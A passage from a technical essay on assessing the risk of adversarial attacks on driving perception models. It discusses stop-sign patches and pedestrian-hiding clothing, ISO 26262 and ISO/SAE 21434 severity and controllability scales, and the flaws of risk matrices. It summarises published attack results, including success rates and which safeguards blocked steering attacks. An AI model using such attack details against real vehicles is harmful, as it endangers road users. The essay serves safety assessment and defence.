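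Severity also depends on the car's settings. At 35 mph, one of the original patches never caused a violation when the car could brake at 6 m/s². When braking was limited to 3.4 m/s², the violation rate was 20% with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of another open-source system. With the weaker braking, the car needs about 36 metres to stop instead of 20, so it has to detect the sign from farther away, where this patch worked better.

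In their later work on commercial cars that remember signs, Wang and colleagues derived how much this memory should hinder a hiding attack. If a sign is visible over a distance d, a car that travels at speed v and needs a time t to memorise the sign gets about d/(vt) chances to do so, and the attack has to defeat all of them. Suppose an attack defeats each chance 90% of the time and the car approaches over 30 metres at 30 mph. The attack then works 79% of the time if memorising takes a full second (about 2.2 chances), but less than 1% of the time if one frame is enough (about 45 chances).

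The car tests showed only that one second is long enough, so Wang and colleagues averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. After this correction, two of the three attacks rarely worked, but the third's success rate fell from 87.1% against the detector to 45.1%. Memory makes attacks harder but doesn't stop all of them. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving.

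Some driving programs also check a model's output before acting on it. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete programs from a public competition in the CARLA driving simulator. The attacker knew everything about the camera model but had no access to the surrounding code. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. Patches designed to steer the car changed the model's predicted path in two of them, TCP and NEAT, but the cars stayed on course.

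In TCP, a rule compares the predicted path with the next GPS point on the route and replaces the steering angle if the two are too far apart. When Wong and colleagues switched the rules off, the attack succeeded. By their analysis, the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. NEAT kept turning correctly without its rules, probably because of the controller that converts predicted paths into steering. These results come from only two locations in one town. The researchers also disabled lighting effects on the patches, which made the attack easier.

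Only the attack that stopped the car worked on all three programs, and many people would rate a stop as less severe than a swerve. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explicitly classes a frozen car as a low-severity disruption and a car that leaves the road or its route as high-severity hijacking. That distinction works in a quiet street, but on a motorway a car that stops for no reason can cause a fatal collision, while one that misses its exit may only arrive late.

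Even experiments that count collisions leave out the last step, from collision to injury. In simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues, the car hit a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt patterned to hide them from the detector in about 47% of runs, or 82% with an improved design. The researchers counted a collision at walking pace after late braking the same as one at 35 mph.

An assessor also has to decide whether to count a tracker or a GPS rule as reducing severity or exposure. If a successful attack is defined as a wrong label, these safeguards reduce severity, because the wrong label often causes no harm. If it is defined as the car running the stop sign, they reduce exposure, because the attack is less likely to succeed. Either definition can work, but an assessor who lowers both grades counts the same safeguard twice. Defining success as running the stop sign fits TARA better, since TARA's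 attack paths lead to a damage scenario such as a collision.

### Severity and impact levels for cars

ISO 26262 grades severity by injuries, from S0 to S3. ISO/SAE 21434 rates safety, financial, operational and privacy damage separately, each on four impact levels. Its safety ratings come from ISO 26262, and an annex suggests criteria for all four kinds of damage, roughly as follows.

| Impact | Safety | Financial | Operational | Privacy |
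|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | S3: life-threatening injuries with uncertain survival, or fatal injuries | Losses the road user may not overcome | A core vehicle function fails | Significant or irreversible harm |
| Major | S2: severe or life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Substantial losses the road user can overcome | An important function fails | Serious harm |
| Moderate | S1: light or moderate injuries | Inconvenient losses | A function partly degrades | Inconvenience |
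| Negligible | S0: no injuries | Little or no loss | No noticeable effect | Little or no effect |

The same rating does not represent the same amount of harm in every column. A patch that leaves a car unable to drive could have a "severe" operational impact without injuring anyone, while "severe" in the safety column can mean a death. A report that gives only the highest of the four ratings should at least name the column it came from.

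The severity of a failure also depends on the situation in which it occurs. Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020), in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, work through an example from the standard in which an attacker interferes with a car's headlamps. They rate the safety impact as major if the lights go out during a drive at night, but only moderate if the driver can't switch them on. The headlamps are off in both cases, but the ratings may differ because a driver whose lights never come on can stay parked.

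### Controllability with and without a driver

ISO 26262 would count much of that difference as controllability, which it grades separately from severity. C0 means people can generally control the situation. C1 means at least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, and C2 means between 90% and 99% can. C3 covers everything below 90%, whether most people could avoid the harm or nobody could.

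ISO/SAE 21434 combines impact with feasibility without a separate controllability rating. EVITA, an earlier European research project on vehicle security, adds one whenever an attack could injure someone, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe. Its levels run from C1 to C4, so a "C3" in EVITA doesn't mean the same thing as a "C3" in ISO 26262.

These levels assume that somebody is driving, so the usual fix for automated cars is to assign the worst level, C3. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), controllability will generally rise to C3 from automation Level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be unable to take over. At Level 3 the car drives itself but can prompt a person to take control, while Levels 4 and 5 need no human fallback. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that losing the driver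 as a safeguard makes stricter integrity requirements unavoidable, and that these requirements spread to older brake and steering parts designed for cars with drivers.

When a vehicle has nobody aboard, controllability depends on how people in the surrounding traffic can react. In *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) rated a truck that follows road workers along the hard shoulder of German motorways at up to 12 km/h. They limited how far the truck could turn its wheels, so that a fault would move it into the traffic lane more slowly and give other drivers more time. This lowered the controllability grade for crossing the lane marking, which reduced the safety requirements on the truck's perception system and shifted the strictest requirements to the steering limit.

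Such a limit also helps against attacks, because it works regardless of what a fooled camera model outputs. However, Stolte and colleagues write that they based their severity and controllability ratings purely on expert judgement.

Other proposals redefine controllability as a property of the vehicle. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) applies the term to the car's ability to avoid or reduce harm with a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) divides it into "predictability", which is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do, and "transferability", which is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a backup system and reach a safe state in time. Transferability classes range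 from T0, for a seamless, fully redundant backup, to T3, for no working backup.

Shinde and colleagues want to base the class on the lower end of a confidence interval for the backup's success rate. To show with 95% confidence that a manoeuvre works at least 99% of the time, a manufacturer would need about 300 independent trials without a failure. They also compare the class a car is designed for with the class it achieves in a given scene. A car designed for T1 might only reach T3 beside a blocked hard shoulder. They would treat a gap of two classes as invalidating the design claim for those conditions.

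Transferability is a sensible replacement for controllability when a component breaks, but it is less convincing for evasion attacks. A broken camera usually triggers the backup system, while a working camera that feeds a fooled model may not, in which case the car drives through the stop sign with no fault detected. A T0 rating based on tests with disconnected sensors is therefore weak evidence that the backup would help against a patch. Assessors should check whether the tests included undetected model errors. If they did not, C3 is the safer assumption.

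### Scales in aviation and medicine

In their guidance for large aeroplanes, the US and European aviation regulators grade the severity of "failure conditions", meaning effects on the aircraft and the people in it. Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, a risk-management standard that lets each manufacturer define its own severity levels. Its companion guide, ISO/TR 24971, suggests five.

| Rank | Aviation | Medical devices |
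|---|---|---|
| 5 | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Catastrophic: death |
| 4 | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | Critical: permanent impairment or irreversible injury |
| 3 | Major: significant loss of safety margin or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Serious: injury that needs medical or surgical treatment |
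| 2 | Minor: slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work | Minor: temporary injury that needs no such treatment |
| 1 | No safety effect | Negligible: inconvenience or temporary discomfort |

A failure that kills one passenger would be hazardous on the aviation scale, catastrophic on the medical one and S3 under ISO 26262. Aviation guidance allows a hazardous failure condition about once in 10 million flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. Those rates apply to random failures, not to deliberate attacks.

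The fields also treat human intervention differently. Aviation includes the crew's workload in the severity category, so a failure that pilots can manage only with great effort rates higher even if everyone lands safely. ISO 14971 accounts for intervention under probability, and allows a manufacturer to estimate separately how likely a dangerous situation is and how likely that situation is to lead to harm. If an attack makes a model miss a tumour on a scan, the possible harm is death from late treatment, and the chance that a radiologist catches the error belongs in the second estimate. Comparing grades across these fields can be misleading without knowing where each one accounts for human intervention.

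### Microsoft's table rates security impact

Microsoft's table for AI vulnerabilities in its products uses four severity grades (low, moderate, important and critical), none of which refers to injury. People may still be tempted to reuse such scales from ordinary software security for cars or medical devices.

In Microsoft's severity table, an evasion attack is critical if it lets the attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on their behalf without that user doing anything, and important if the user has to click on something. An attack that only manipulates the model's output gets no severity grade. Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it under a separate policy. A patch that hides a stop sign only manipulates an output, so a literal reading of the table would leave it ungraded.

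Copying a highly confidential model is rated critical, although it does not change how a vehicle drives. Poisoning is rated critical if the model's decisions affect other users and low if they affect only the attacker. The poisoning rule would suit a car reasonably well, but it would give a poisoned parking aid the same rating as a poisoned pedestrian detector.

The table is reasonable for its purpose of sorting reports about online products. One of its rules would also improve ratings for vehicles. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* counts an evasion attack as a vulnerability only if altering valid inputs consistently causes errors and has a demonstrable security impact. Replacing "security impact" with "effect on the vehicle" would exclude patches that fool a detector but leave the car's behaviour unchanged.

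Microsoft's severity grades overlap with exposure because they take into account how easy an attack is, which depends partly on whether a victim has to click. Combining such a grade with a feasibility rating would count the attacker's effort twice.

### Worst case or worst credible case

If a driving model misses a stop sign, the error could kill people, though it usually won't. Some assessors rate the severity of such an error by the worst outcome they can imagine, and others by the worst outcome they consider realistic.

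Rating severity by the worst case is simpler because nobody has to estimate how busy the junction is, and it covers an attacker who waits for the school run. But nearly every function that steers or brakes a car can kill someone in some situation, and if they all rate S3, severity no longer helps anyone decide what to fix first.

Using the worst credible case separates attacks better, but it makes the severity grade depend on a probability. "Credible" has no fixed meaning, so one assessor may set the threshold at one in ten and another at one in a thousand. A manufacturer could also dismiss inconvenient scenarios as not credible. An annex to ISO 26262 does give a number, based on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade injuries from 1 to 6. The annex assigns S3 to a type of accident with more than a 10% chance of an injury at level 5 or 6, so a type of crash that kills one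 time in 50 could fall below S3.

For attacks, the most defensible choice is probably to rate the worst outcome the attacker can cause with the access and effort assumed in the exposure rating. The two ratings have to describe the same scenario, as the printed patch from the feasibility example shows. The feasibility of the black-box version was high at a quiet junction, where there may be nobody to hit, and only medium at a busy one, where a fatal collision is more likely. An assessor who combines the feasibility from the quiet junction with the severity from the busy one gets a rating that fits neither junction.

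### One crash or a whole fleet

ISO 26262 assigns its highest severity level, S3, to an accident whether it kills one person or twenty, and even if the same fault causes that accident in a thousand cars. This makes sense for worn parts, because each part fails separately and a higher failure rate can account for the total harm. It also spares assessors from guessing how many cars an attacker will reach. But the scale leaves out most of the harm from a malicious update that disables the brakes of every car on the same morning.

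EVITA's safety scores depend on how serious the injuries are and whether the attack affects more than one vehicle. According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, light or moderate injuries score 1, severe injuries 2, and life-threatening or fatal injuries 3. Each score rises by one if the attack affects multiple vehicles, up to a maximum of 4. One fatal crash therefore scores the same as severe injuries in several cars, which is a value judgement that a user of the scale may not notice.

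The increase is also the same for two vehicles as for two million. The levels on EVITA's financial scale stand for losses of roughly €10, €100 and €1,000, so adding a level for multiple vehicles multiplies the loss by ten, as if only about ten vehicles were affected. A €10 loss for each of 100,000 owners totals €1 million, yet it scores 2, the same as one owner losing €100.

All cars of a model usually run the same software, so almost any weakness in it could affect multiple vehicles. If assessors raise the severity level every time for this reason, the increase no longer distinguishes one attack from another. Attacks do differ in how they spread, however. A poisoned update reaches every car that installs it, while a sticker on a road sign affects only the cars that pass that sign, and each additional sticker takes another trip to put up. It would be more informative to grade the harm to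 one vehicle and record separately how many vehicles a single attack can reach before the manufacturer can stop it.

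## Combining two ratings in a matrix, and the errors this causes

Most schemes use a table to combine an attack's exposure and severity ratings. Whoever designs the table has to decide how to weigh exposure against severity, such as whether an easy attack that breaks someone's leg matters more than a difficult one that kills. The car industry uses one such table for accidental malfunctions and another for attacks.

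### From three ratings to an ASIL

In HARA, a team combines severity, operational exposure and controllability into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. ASIL D has the strictest development requirements and ASIL A the least strict. A rating of QM ("quality management") means the company's ordinary quality processes are enough.

| Severity | Operational exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
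| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The table is equivalent to a sum. Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that adding the three numbers gives a rating of QM for totals up to 6, A for 7, B for 8, C for 9 and D for 10. He also writes that dropping from D to C halves the development effort, but he gives no figures.

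A team would probably choose S3 and C3 for a driverless car that misses a stop sign. In the earlier example with one stop sign per half-hour drive, operational exposure was E2 by share of driving time and E4 by frequency. Rating exposure by time therefore leads to ASIL B, while rating it by frequency leads to ASIL D.

Adding the ranks has some justification because the exposure and controllability scales are roughly logarithmic. The boundaries between E2, E3 and E4 are at 1% and 10% of driving time, and those between C1, C2 and C3 are at 1% and 10% of people failing to avoid the harm. Each step is roughly a factor of ten, so adding steps amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. Severity has no such numbers, so treating the step from S2 to S3 as equal to one step of operational exposure is a value judgement.

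The levels are also so wide that they can put hazards in the wrong order. Suppose a potentially fatal hazard can arise during 9% of driving time, and 9% of drivers would fail to avoid the harm. It is rated S3, E3 and C2, which gives ASIL B. Another potentially fatal hazard can arise during 1.1% of driving time, and 11% of drivers would fail to avoid the harm. It is rated S3, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL C. Multiplying the percentages gives 0.81% for the ASIL B hazard and 0.12% for the ASIL C one. If the underlying faults are equally frequent, the ASIL B hazard is almost seven times as likely to hurt someone, despite its less strict requirements.

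ISO 26262 lets a team split a strict safety requirement between subsystems with lower integrity levels if the subsystems are independent, redundant and diverse. Two cameras running the same network would not meet that condition.

### The matrix and the formula in ISO/SAE 21434

TARA combines only impact and attack feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a table for this, but an annex contains an example. *A Risk Assessment Framework Based on Fuzzy Logic for Automotive Systems* (Merola, Bernardeschi and Lami, 2024) reprints it.

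| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If hiding a stop sign has a severe impact, the black-box patch scored earlier gets a 5 because its feasibility is high, and the white-box patch gets a 3 because its feasibility is low. In the headlamp example, Dantas and colleagues give a 4 to the attack that turns the lights off at night (major impact, high feasibility) and a 2 to the one that stops the driver from switching them on (moderate impact, medium feasibility). They used only the safety impact for these scores, but they also rated the operational impact of both attacks as major, and using that rating would raise the 2 to a 3.

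The annex also offers a formula,

R = 1 + I × F,

where I and F are numbers that stand for the impact and feasibility levels. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* uses it, and its results pin down some of the multipliers. Severe times high must be 4, severe times low must be 2, and negligible must be 0. The values 0, 1, 1.5 and 2, from the lowest level of each scale to the highest, fit all of these. The values for major, moderate, medium and very low are assumptions, so a team should take the actual ones from the standard.

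| Impact | Feasibility | Matrix | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | High | 5 | 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 |
| Severe | Low | 3 | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 |
| Severe | Very low | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 |
| Major | High | 4 | 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 |
| Major | Medium | 3 | 1 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.25 |
| Major | Low | 2 | 1 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.5 |
| Moderate | High | 3 | 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 |
| Moderate | Medium | 2 | 1 + 1 × 1.5 = 2.5 |

With these multipliers, four of the 16 cells differ, and the eight that the table leaves out agree.

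Without rounding, no other choice of multipliers would make the two methods match everywhere. At very low feasibility, the matrix gives 2 for a severe impact, so the multiplier for very low feasibility can't be zero. The matrix gives 1 for a major impact at the same feasibility, so the multiplier for major impact would have to be zero. But then a major impact with high feasibility would also score 1, while the matrix gives it 4.

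The cell for severe impact and very low feasibility matters most, because the formula gives a possible death the same value as no harm. Krisper warns that when ratings are multiplied, a zero makes the product zero, however high the other ratings are. Under the attack-vector approach, an assessor who classes stickers as "physical" always rates their feasibility very low. The formula would then give every sticker attack a value of 1, even one that reliably kills people.

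How much the other differences matter depends on how many threats are in those cells. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses language models to draft attack paths and ratings. It reports how many threat scenarios for one car's internal network fell in each cell of the matrix. Of the 101 scenarios, 2 are at level 5, 18 at level 4, 17 at level 3, 31 at level 2 and 33 at level 1. Two scenarios picked at random would share a level about a quarter of the time.

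Yang and colleagues select threats rated level 3 or higher for penetration testing, in which testers try to carry out the attack. There are 37 such scenarios, and another 23 are in the two cells where the formula gives 2.5. Breier and Hou describe the risk value as an integer, so a team that uses the formula has to round. Rounding 2.5 up would raise the number of scenarios to test from 37 to 60.

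### Several paths to one threat

A threat may have many attack paths but gets only one risk value. The standard's example rule uses the most feasible path, which makes sense if the attacker picks the easiest. If hiding the stop sign has a black-box path with high feasibility and a white-box path with low feasibility, it has a risk value of 5. If the manufacturer shows that patches computed on public models don't work on its network, only the white-box path remains, and the value falls to 3.

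An attacker has to complete every step in a path, so the hardest step determines how difficult the path is. Yang and colleagues take the highest score for each factor among the steps. This works for expertise, since someone skilled enough for the hardest step can usually do the rest, but it underestimates time when the steps are done in sequence. Three steps of three weeks each are scored as three weeks instead of nine, a difference of 13 attack-potential points.

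The rule for paths also ignores how many there are. If ten paths each had an independent 10% chance of working, at least one would work about 65% of the time, yet the threat would get the same rating as one with a single such path. A manufacturer that closed nine of the ten would see no change in the rating. The rule is reasonable for deciding whether a threat needs attention, but poor for measuring progress in reducing it.

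### Five attacks with the same risk value

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack* applies the matrix to seven attacks on messages inside a simulated car. The attacks target a conventional lane-keeping controller, not a machine-learning model, although five of the seven intrusion monitors are learned models. Five of the attacks combine severe impact with high feasibility, so each gets a 5, even though the monitors barely detect one of them and flag another almost continuously.

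The paper therefore proposes an evasion factor E, equal to 1 minus the highest alarm rate of any monitor, and changes the formula to

R = 1 + I × F × E.

| Attack | Standard value | Highest alarm rate | Value with evasion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free stealthy | 5 | 2.4% | 4.91 |
| Plateau | 5 | 66% | 2.35 |
| Replay | 5 | 79% | 1.83 |
| Fuzzing | 5 | 99.9% | 1.01 |
| Denial of service | 5 | 100% | 1.00 |
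| Model-based stealthy | 3 | 2.2% | 2.96 |

With the evasion factor, the model-based attack, which had a standard value of 3, ranks above four attacks that had a 5. The new figures use data that the matrix leaves out, but they are hard to interpret because the alarm rate is the share of measurements that set off an alarm, and the simulated car takes 1,000 measurements per second. The plateau attack sets off a monitor thousands of times in under ten seconds, so an evasion factor of 0.34 does not mean that the attack goes unnoticed a third of the time.

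One monitor detected the denial-of-service attack immediately, but the car still left its lane for about a second. Yet the new value of 1 is what an attack with negligible impact would get. Krisper raises a similar objection to a method for analysing component failures that gives a lower score to failures that are easy to detect, and asks whether being detectable makes a hazard less severe. An alarm should lower the rating only if the driver or a backup system can act on it in time.

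Even the five-way tie depends on the boundary between major and severe, which the paper rates as one second or more outside the lane. The denial-of-service attack kept the car outside for 1.02 seconds, so it would have scored 4 if the car had returned a few hundredths of a second sooner. The plateau attack kept the car outside for about nine seconds and took it up to 64 metres off course, but 5 was the highest score it could get.

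### Why matrices put risks in the wrong order

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of tables that combine frequency with severity. He found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). They can assign the same level to very different risks, or a higher level to a smaller risk than to a larger one.

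A small matrix can put two attacks in the wrong order or fail to separate them. Suppose likelihood and harm are each scored from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. Attacks that are low on both axes are rated "low", those that are high on both are rated "high", and the rest are rated "medium". If attacks are spread evenly over the matrix, two random attacks get the same rating in three-eighths of cases. In half of all cases, exactly one of them is medium, and the order may be wrong. The order is certain to be right only in the remaining eighth, where one attack is low and the other is high.

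An attack with a harm and likelihood of 0.45 each is low on both axes, and the product of the two values is about 0.20. An attack with a harm of 0.55 and a likelihood of 0.10 is rated medium, and its product is 0.055. The matrix ranks the second attack higher, although its risk is about a quarter of the first's.

Moving the cut would not help for long. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that works through Cox's proofs, explains why. Attacks with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, xy = n. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so they can't follow the curve, and some cells will always contain risks both larger and smaller than those in neighbouring cells.

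The same thing can happen with a real standard. In an example that Krisper takes from Cox, one fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military safety standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency. But each small spill counts as negligible, so the first fault comes out as a medium risk and the second as a high one, even though the second spills less fuel overall.

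Cox's most damaging result is that a matrix can do worse than guessing when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the worse hazards tend to be rarer. Suppose that frequency and severity add up to 0.75 for every attack. The attacks rated low have values between 0.25 and 0.5 on both axes, so their risks (frequency times severity) are between 0.125 and 0.141. All the others are rated medium because they are above 0.5 on one axis and below 0.25 on the other, but their risks are all below 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks every medium attack above every low one when the medium attack is in fact the smaller risk, whereas a coin toss would get about half of these comparisons right.

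More severe attacks are probably less feasible in practice too, since tampering with a whole fleet usually takes more work than putting up a sticker. In Yang and colleagues' counts, 6 of the 22 severe scenarios have medium or high feasibility, compared with 39 of the other 79. This pattern is much weaker than the one in the example and isn't enough to show that the matrix does worse than chance.

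Cox also worked out what a matrix must look like to avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late describes three conditions:

- Every risk at the top level is larger than every risk at the bottom level.
- A small increase in both values never jumps from the bottom level straight to the top.
- Equal risks get equal levels, at least at the two extremes.

Every cell with the lowest likelihood or the lowest harm must therefore have the bottom level. A table with three rows, three columns and three levels has only one possible arrangement, with five cells at the bottom level, three in the middle and one at the top.

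The example matrix in ISO/SAE 21434 breaks this rule in one cell, the 2 for a severe impact with very low feasibility. The formula satisfies the rule if it has a zero there. The rule assumes the lowest band starts at zero, so the risk in this cell can be arbitrarily small. A committee that refuses to rank a possible death lowest could reasonably keep the 2.

This analysis treats risk as likelihood times harm, but attack feasibility leaves out whether anyone will try the attack, so it is not a likelihood. A matrix that uses feasibility could therefore satisfy all of Cox's conditions and still not rank attacks by expected harm.

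### Design choices that change the ranking

Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices, grouped by stage of work, from choosing the factors to making the decision. There are somewhat fewer than 24 separate problems, because correlated factors, arithmetic on ordinal scales and the loss of information about uncertainty each appear twice. Some of the problems are not specific to matrices. Krisper accepts that quantitative methods can also overlook an important factor, and that a predicted event may be years away, by which time few people check the prediction.

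One of his less familiar points is that errors arise when a matrix combines a linear scale with a logarithmic one. Moving up one level might raise a quantity from 20 to 40 on the linear scale, but from 20 to 200 on the logarithmic scale. A rule that treats both as one step gives the logarithmic factor far too little weight. This could easily happen in a scheme that pairs ISO 26262's operational exposure, which has roughly tenfold steps, with a home-made severity scale.

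*Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a 2014 article in the oil-industry journal JPT, summarises a study in which petroleum engineers Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel tested how much such choices matter. They reviewed 30 papers that recommended risk matrices and demonstrated one. In 25 of the papers, a higher score meant a higher probability or a worse outcome, while the other five used lower scores for this.

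Reversing the numbering of both scales can reverse a ranking based on multiplied scores. Suppose attack A has severity 5 and likelihood 1 on five-level scales where 5 is highest, and attack B has severity 3 and likelihood 2. The products are 5 for A and 6 for B, so B ranks as more urgent. If 1 is highest instead, A scores 1 and 5, with a product of 5, and B scores 3 and 4, with a product of 12. The lower product is now more urgent, so A comes first. Adding the scores avoids this problem, because reversing both scales also reverses the order of the sums, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The ASIL table would give the same ranking under either numbering, but a formula that multiplies impact by feasibility might not.

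Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also varied the boundaries between categories and found that small changes could cause large changes in the ranking. They concluded that the guidance from such a matrix is arbitrary. In most of the papers, the colours were also inconsistent, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. These findings come from oil and gas, and a vehicle matrix need not have the same flaws. But ISO/SAE 21434 leaves the table to each company, so a company could make the same errors.

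### What more levels would cure

More levels reduce the number of ties and make many errors smaller. If both axes of the invented matrix have ten equal bands and the score is the product of the band numbers, the attack with values of 0.45 and 0.45 correctly scores higher (25) than the one with 0.55 and 0.10 (at most 12).

Some reversals remain. An attack with 0.49 on both axes scores 25, while one with 0.51 on one axis and 0.41 on the other scores 30, although its product is lower (0.209 against 0.240). An error of that size hardly matters. The errors stay large near the edges of the matrix, including the corner that holds rare attacks with terrible results. An attack with 0.29 on both axes scores 9, while one with a harm of 0.95 and a likelihood of 0.01 scores 10, although its product is only about a ninth as large.

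Bands that grow by a factor of ten suit such cases better than bands of equal width. Krisper points out that a linear scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1 would need 1,000 levels, while a logarithmic scale needs only four.

An extra level can also be worthwhile at the top of the scale. JPT mentions a matrix whose highest category covers every loss above $20 million, so it treats a $20 million loss like a $50 billion one. ISO 26262's top severity class, S3, is similarly open-ended, and adding a level for harm across a fleet would separate a malicious update from an adversarial sticker.

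More levels also create more borders for assessors to disagree about. A finer scale doesn't help an assessor who doesn't know whether the search for a working patch takes four weeks or five. Krisper notes that coarse scales are easier to judge, and that people tend to avoid the extreme levels, so a five-level scale may work like a three-level one. A scale with an even number of levels has no neutral middle, so the assessor must lean one way.

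Merola and colleagues replace the hard borders with fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two neighbouring levels. An attack rated near the border between medium and high feasibility then gets an intermediate risk value, so the risk no longer jumps at the border. On a case from ISO/SAE 21434, their results were in line with those of the traditional method and also showed how widely the risk might vary around the central value. But somebody still has to choose how the levels overlap and write the rules that combine them.

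A scale can't separate attacks by something it doesn't measure, however many levels it has. The five attacks that scored 5 differ mainly in how easily a monitor detects them. Splitting impact and feasibility into 100 levels each might break the tie, but it wouldn't rank the attacks by how easily they are detected.

### Using a matrix anyway

Krisper wants to avoid risk matrices altogether and use quantitative methods, one of which his own research group is developing. The petroleum engineers put the burden of proof on anyone who recommends matrices, and they found no published study in which a matrix had improved decisions. Cox takes a milder position, advising that matrices be used with caution and only with a careful explanation of the judgements they contain. The mathematical results show which errors can happen, but there is little evidence either way on how often those errors lead teams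 to make worse decisions.

One defence of the matrix is that it helps people discuss risks. A security specialist and a brake engineer can place a threat in a cell within minutes, and if they choose different cells, they may discover that one was picturing a quiet junction and the other a busy one. Agreeing on a probability distribution would take them far longer. Eight to Late argues similarly in the comments below the post, where a reader describes how engineers on a crewed spaceflight programme define each level in specific technical terms. Eight to Late accepts that such effort is justified for spaceflight, but says a quick and rough analysis may suit other projects. Krisper warns, though, that simply discussing risks can give people a sense of achievement without making anything safer.

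Another defence of the matrix is that it leaves a record. According to Breier and Hou, a company that shares a risk, or retains it on the basis of assumptions, has to write down its reasons as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can then monitor. For a sign reader, the claim might be that adversarial patches computed on public models do not work on the company's network. A later engineer can test that claim, which makes it much more useful than the risk value of 3 it supports, so a spreadsheet of risk values without such reasons is a poor record.

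A company can also treat its matrix as a policy instead of an estimate. For example, it may decide in advance to review every threat with a severe impact, however hard the attack. Then the 2 in the corner of the ISO/SAE 21434 matrix is a choice about priorities, which can be reasonable even though the product of likelihood and harm might be tiny. Cox's argument about money still applies, because the company can't tell from the levels how much risk a given fix would remove or what it would cost.

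Weather forecasters have done the most careful recent work on repairing the matrix itself. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology set out a scheme in which the warning level can never fall when a hazard becomes more likely or more severe. The scheme defines every category with numbers. In their example for heavy rain in Sydney, the severity columns start at 100, 150 and 200 mm in 24 hours, and the probability rows are divided at 10%, 40% and 70%.

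Their severity categories are nested, so "moderate or greater" includes severe and extreme rain. They explain why with two forecasts. One gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. The other gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse. With separate categories, only the second, milder forecast reaches the 10% threshold for a warning. Nesting gives the more dangerous forecast a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, so it triggers a warning too. The forecaster chooses a cell in every column, and the highest level among those cells becomes the warning.

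Nesting would help with the dispute about worst cases and worst credible cases. Assessors could estimate the chance of at least a light injury, at least a severe injury, and a death, and take the highest level the matrix gives, instead of arguing about whether a death at the junction is credible. Nesting would not prevent the reversals that Cox describes, because it guarantees a sensible order when one attack is at least as likely and at least as harmful as another, but not when one is more likely and the other more harmful.

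Taggart and Wilke also require the lowest level for every cell in the bottom row, where the probability may be close to zero. They criticise the UK Met Office's published matrix for having a yellow warning there because, taken literally, it would keep the country under a permanent warning. Similarly, the 2 for severe impact and very low feasibility means that no defence could bring the risk value of a car function that can kill somebody down to 1. This is harmless if a 2 requires only a note in the file, but it wastes effort if a 2 requires a new countermeasure.

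They consider their scheme suitable for other kinds of risk, provided that the matrix models the risk adequately. The scheme also includes a way to score forecasters against what happened. This works for heavy rain in Sydney because forecasts are issued daily and forecasters can observe whether the rain fell. But an assessor who gives a patch attack a 10% chance of killing someone may never find out whether that estimate was good.

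## Combining many factors in a weighted score

A two-axis matrix leaves out an attack's success rate and whether anyone would notice the attack. Some schemes combine separate ratings for five, ten or more factors into one score. This score includes more information, but somebody still has to choose the ratings and decide how much each factor counts.

### Averaging five ratings with DREAD

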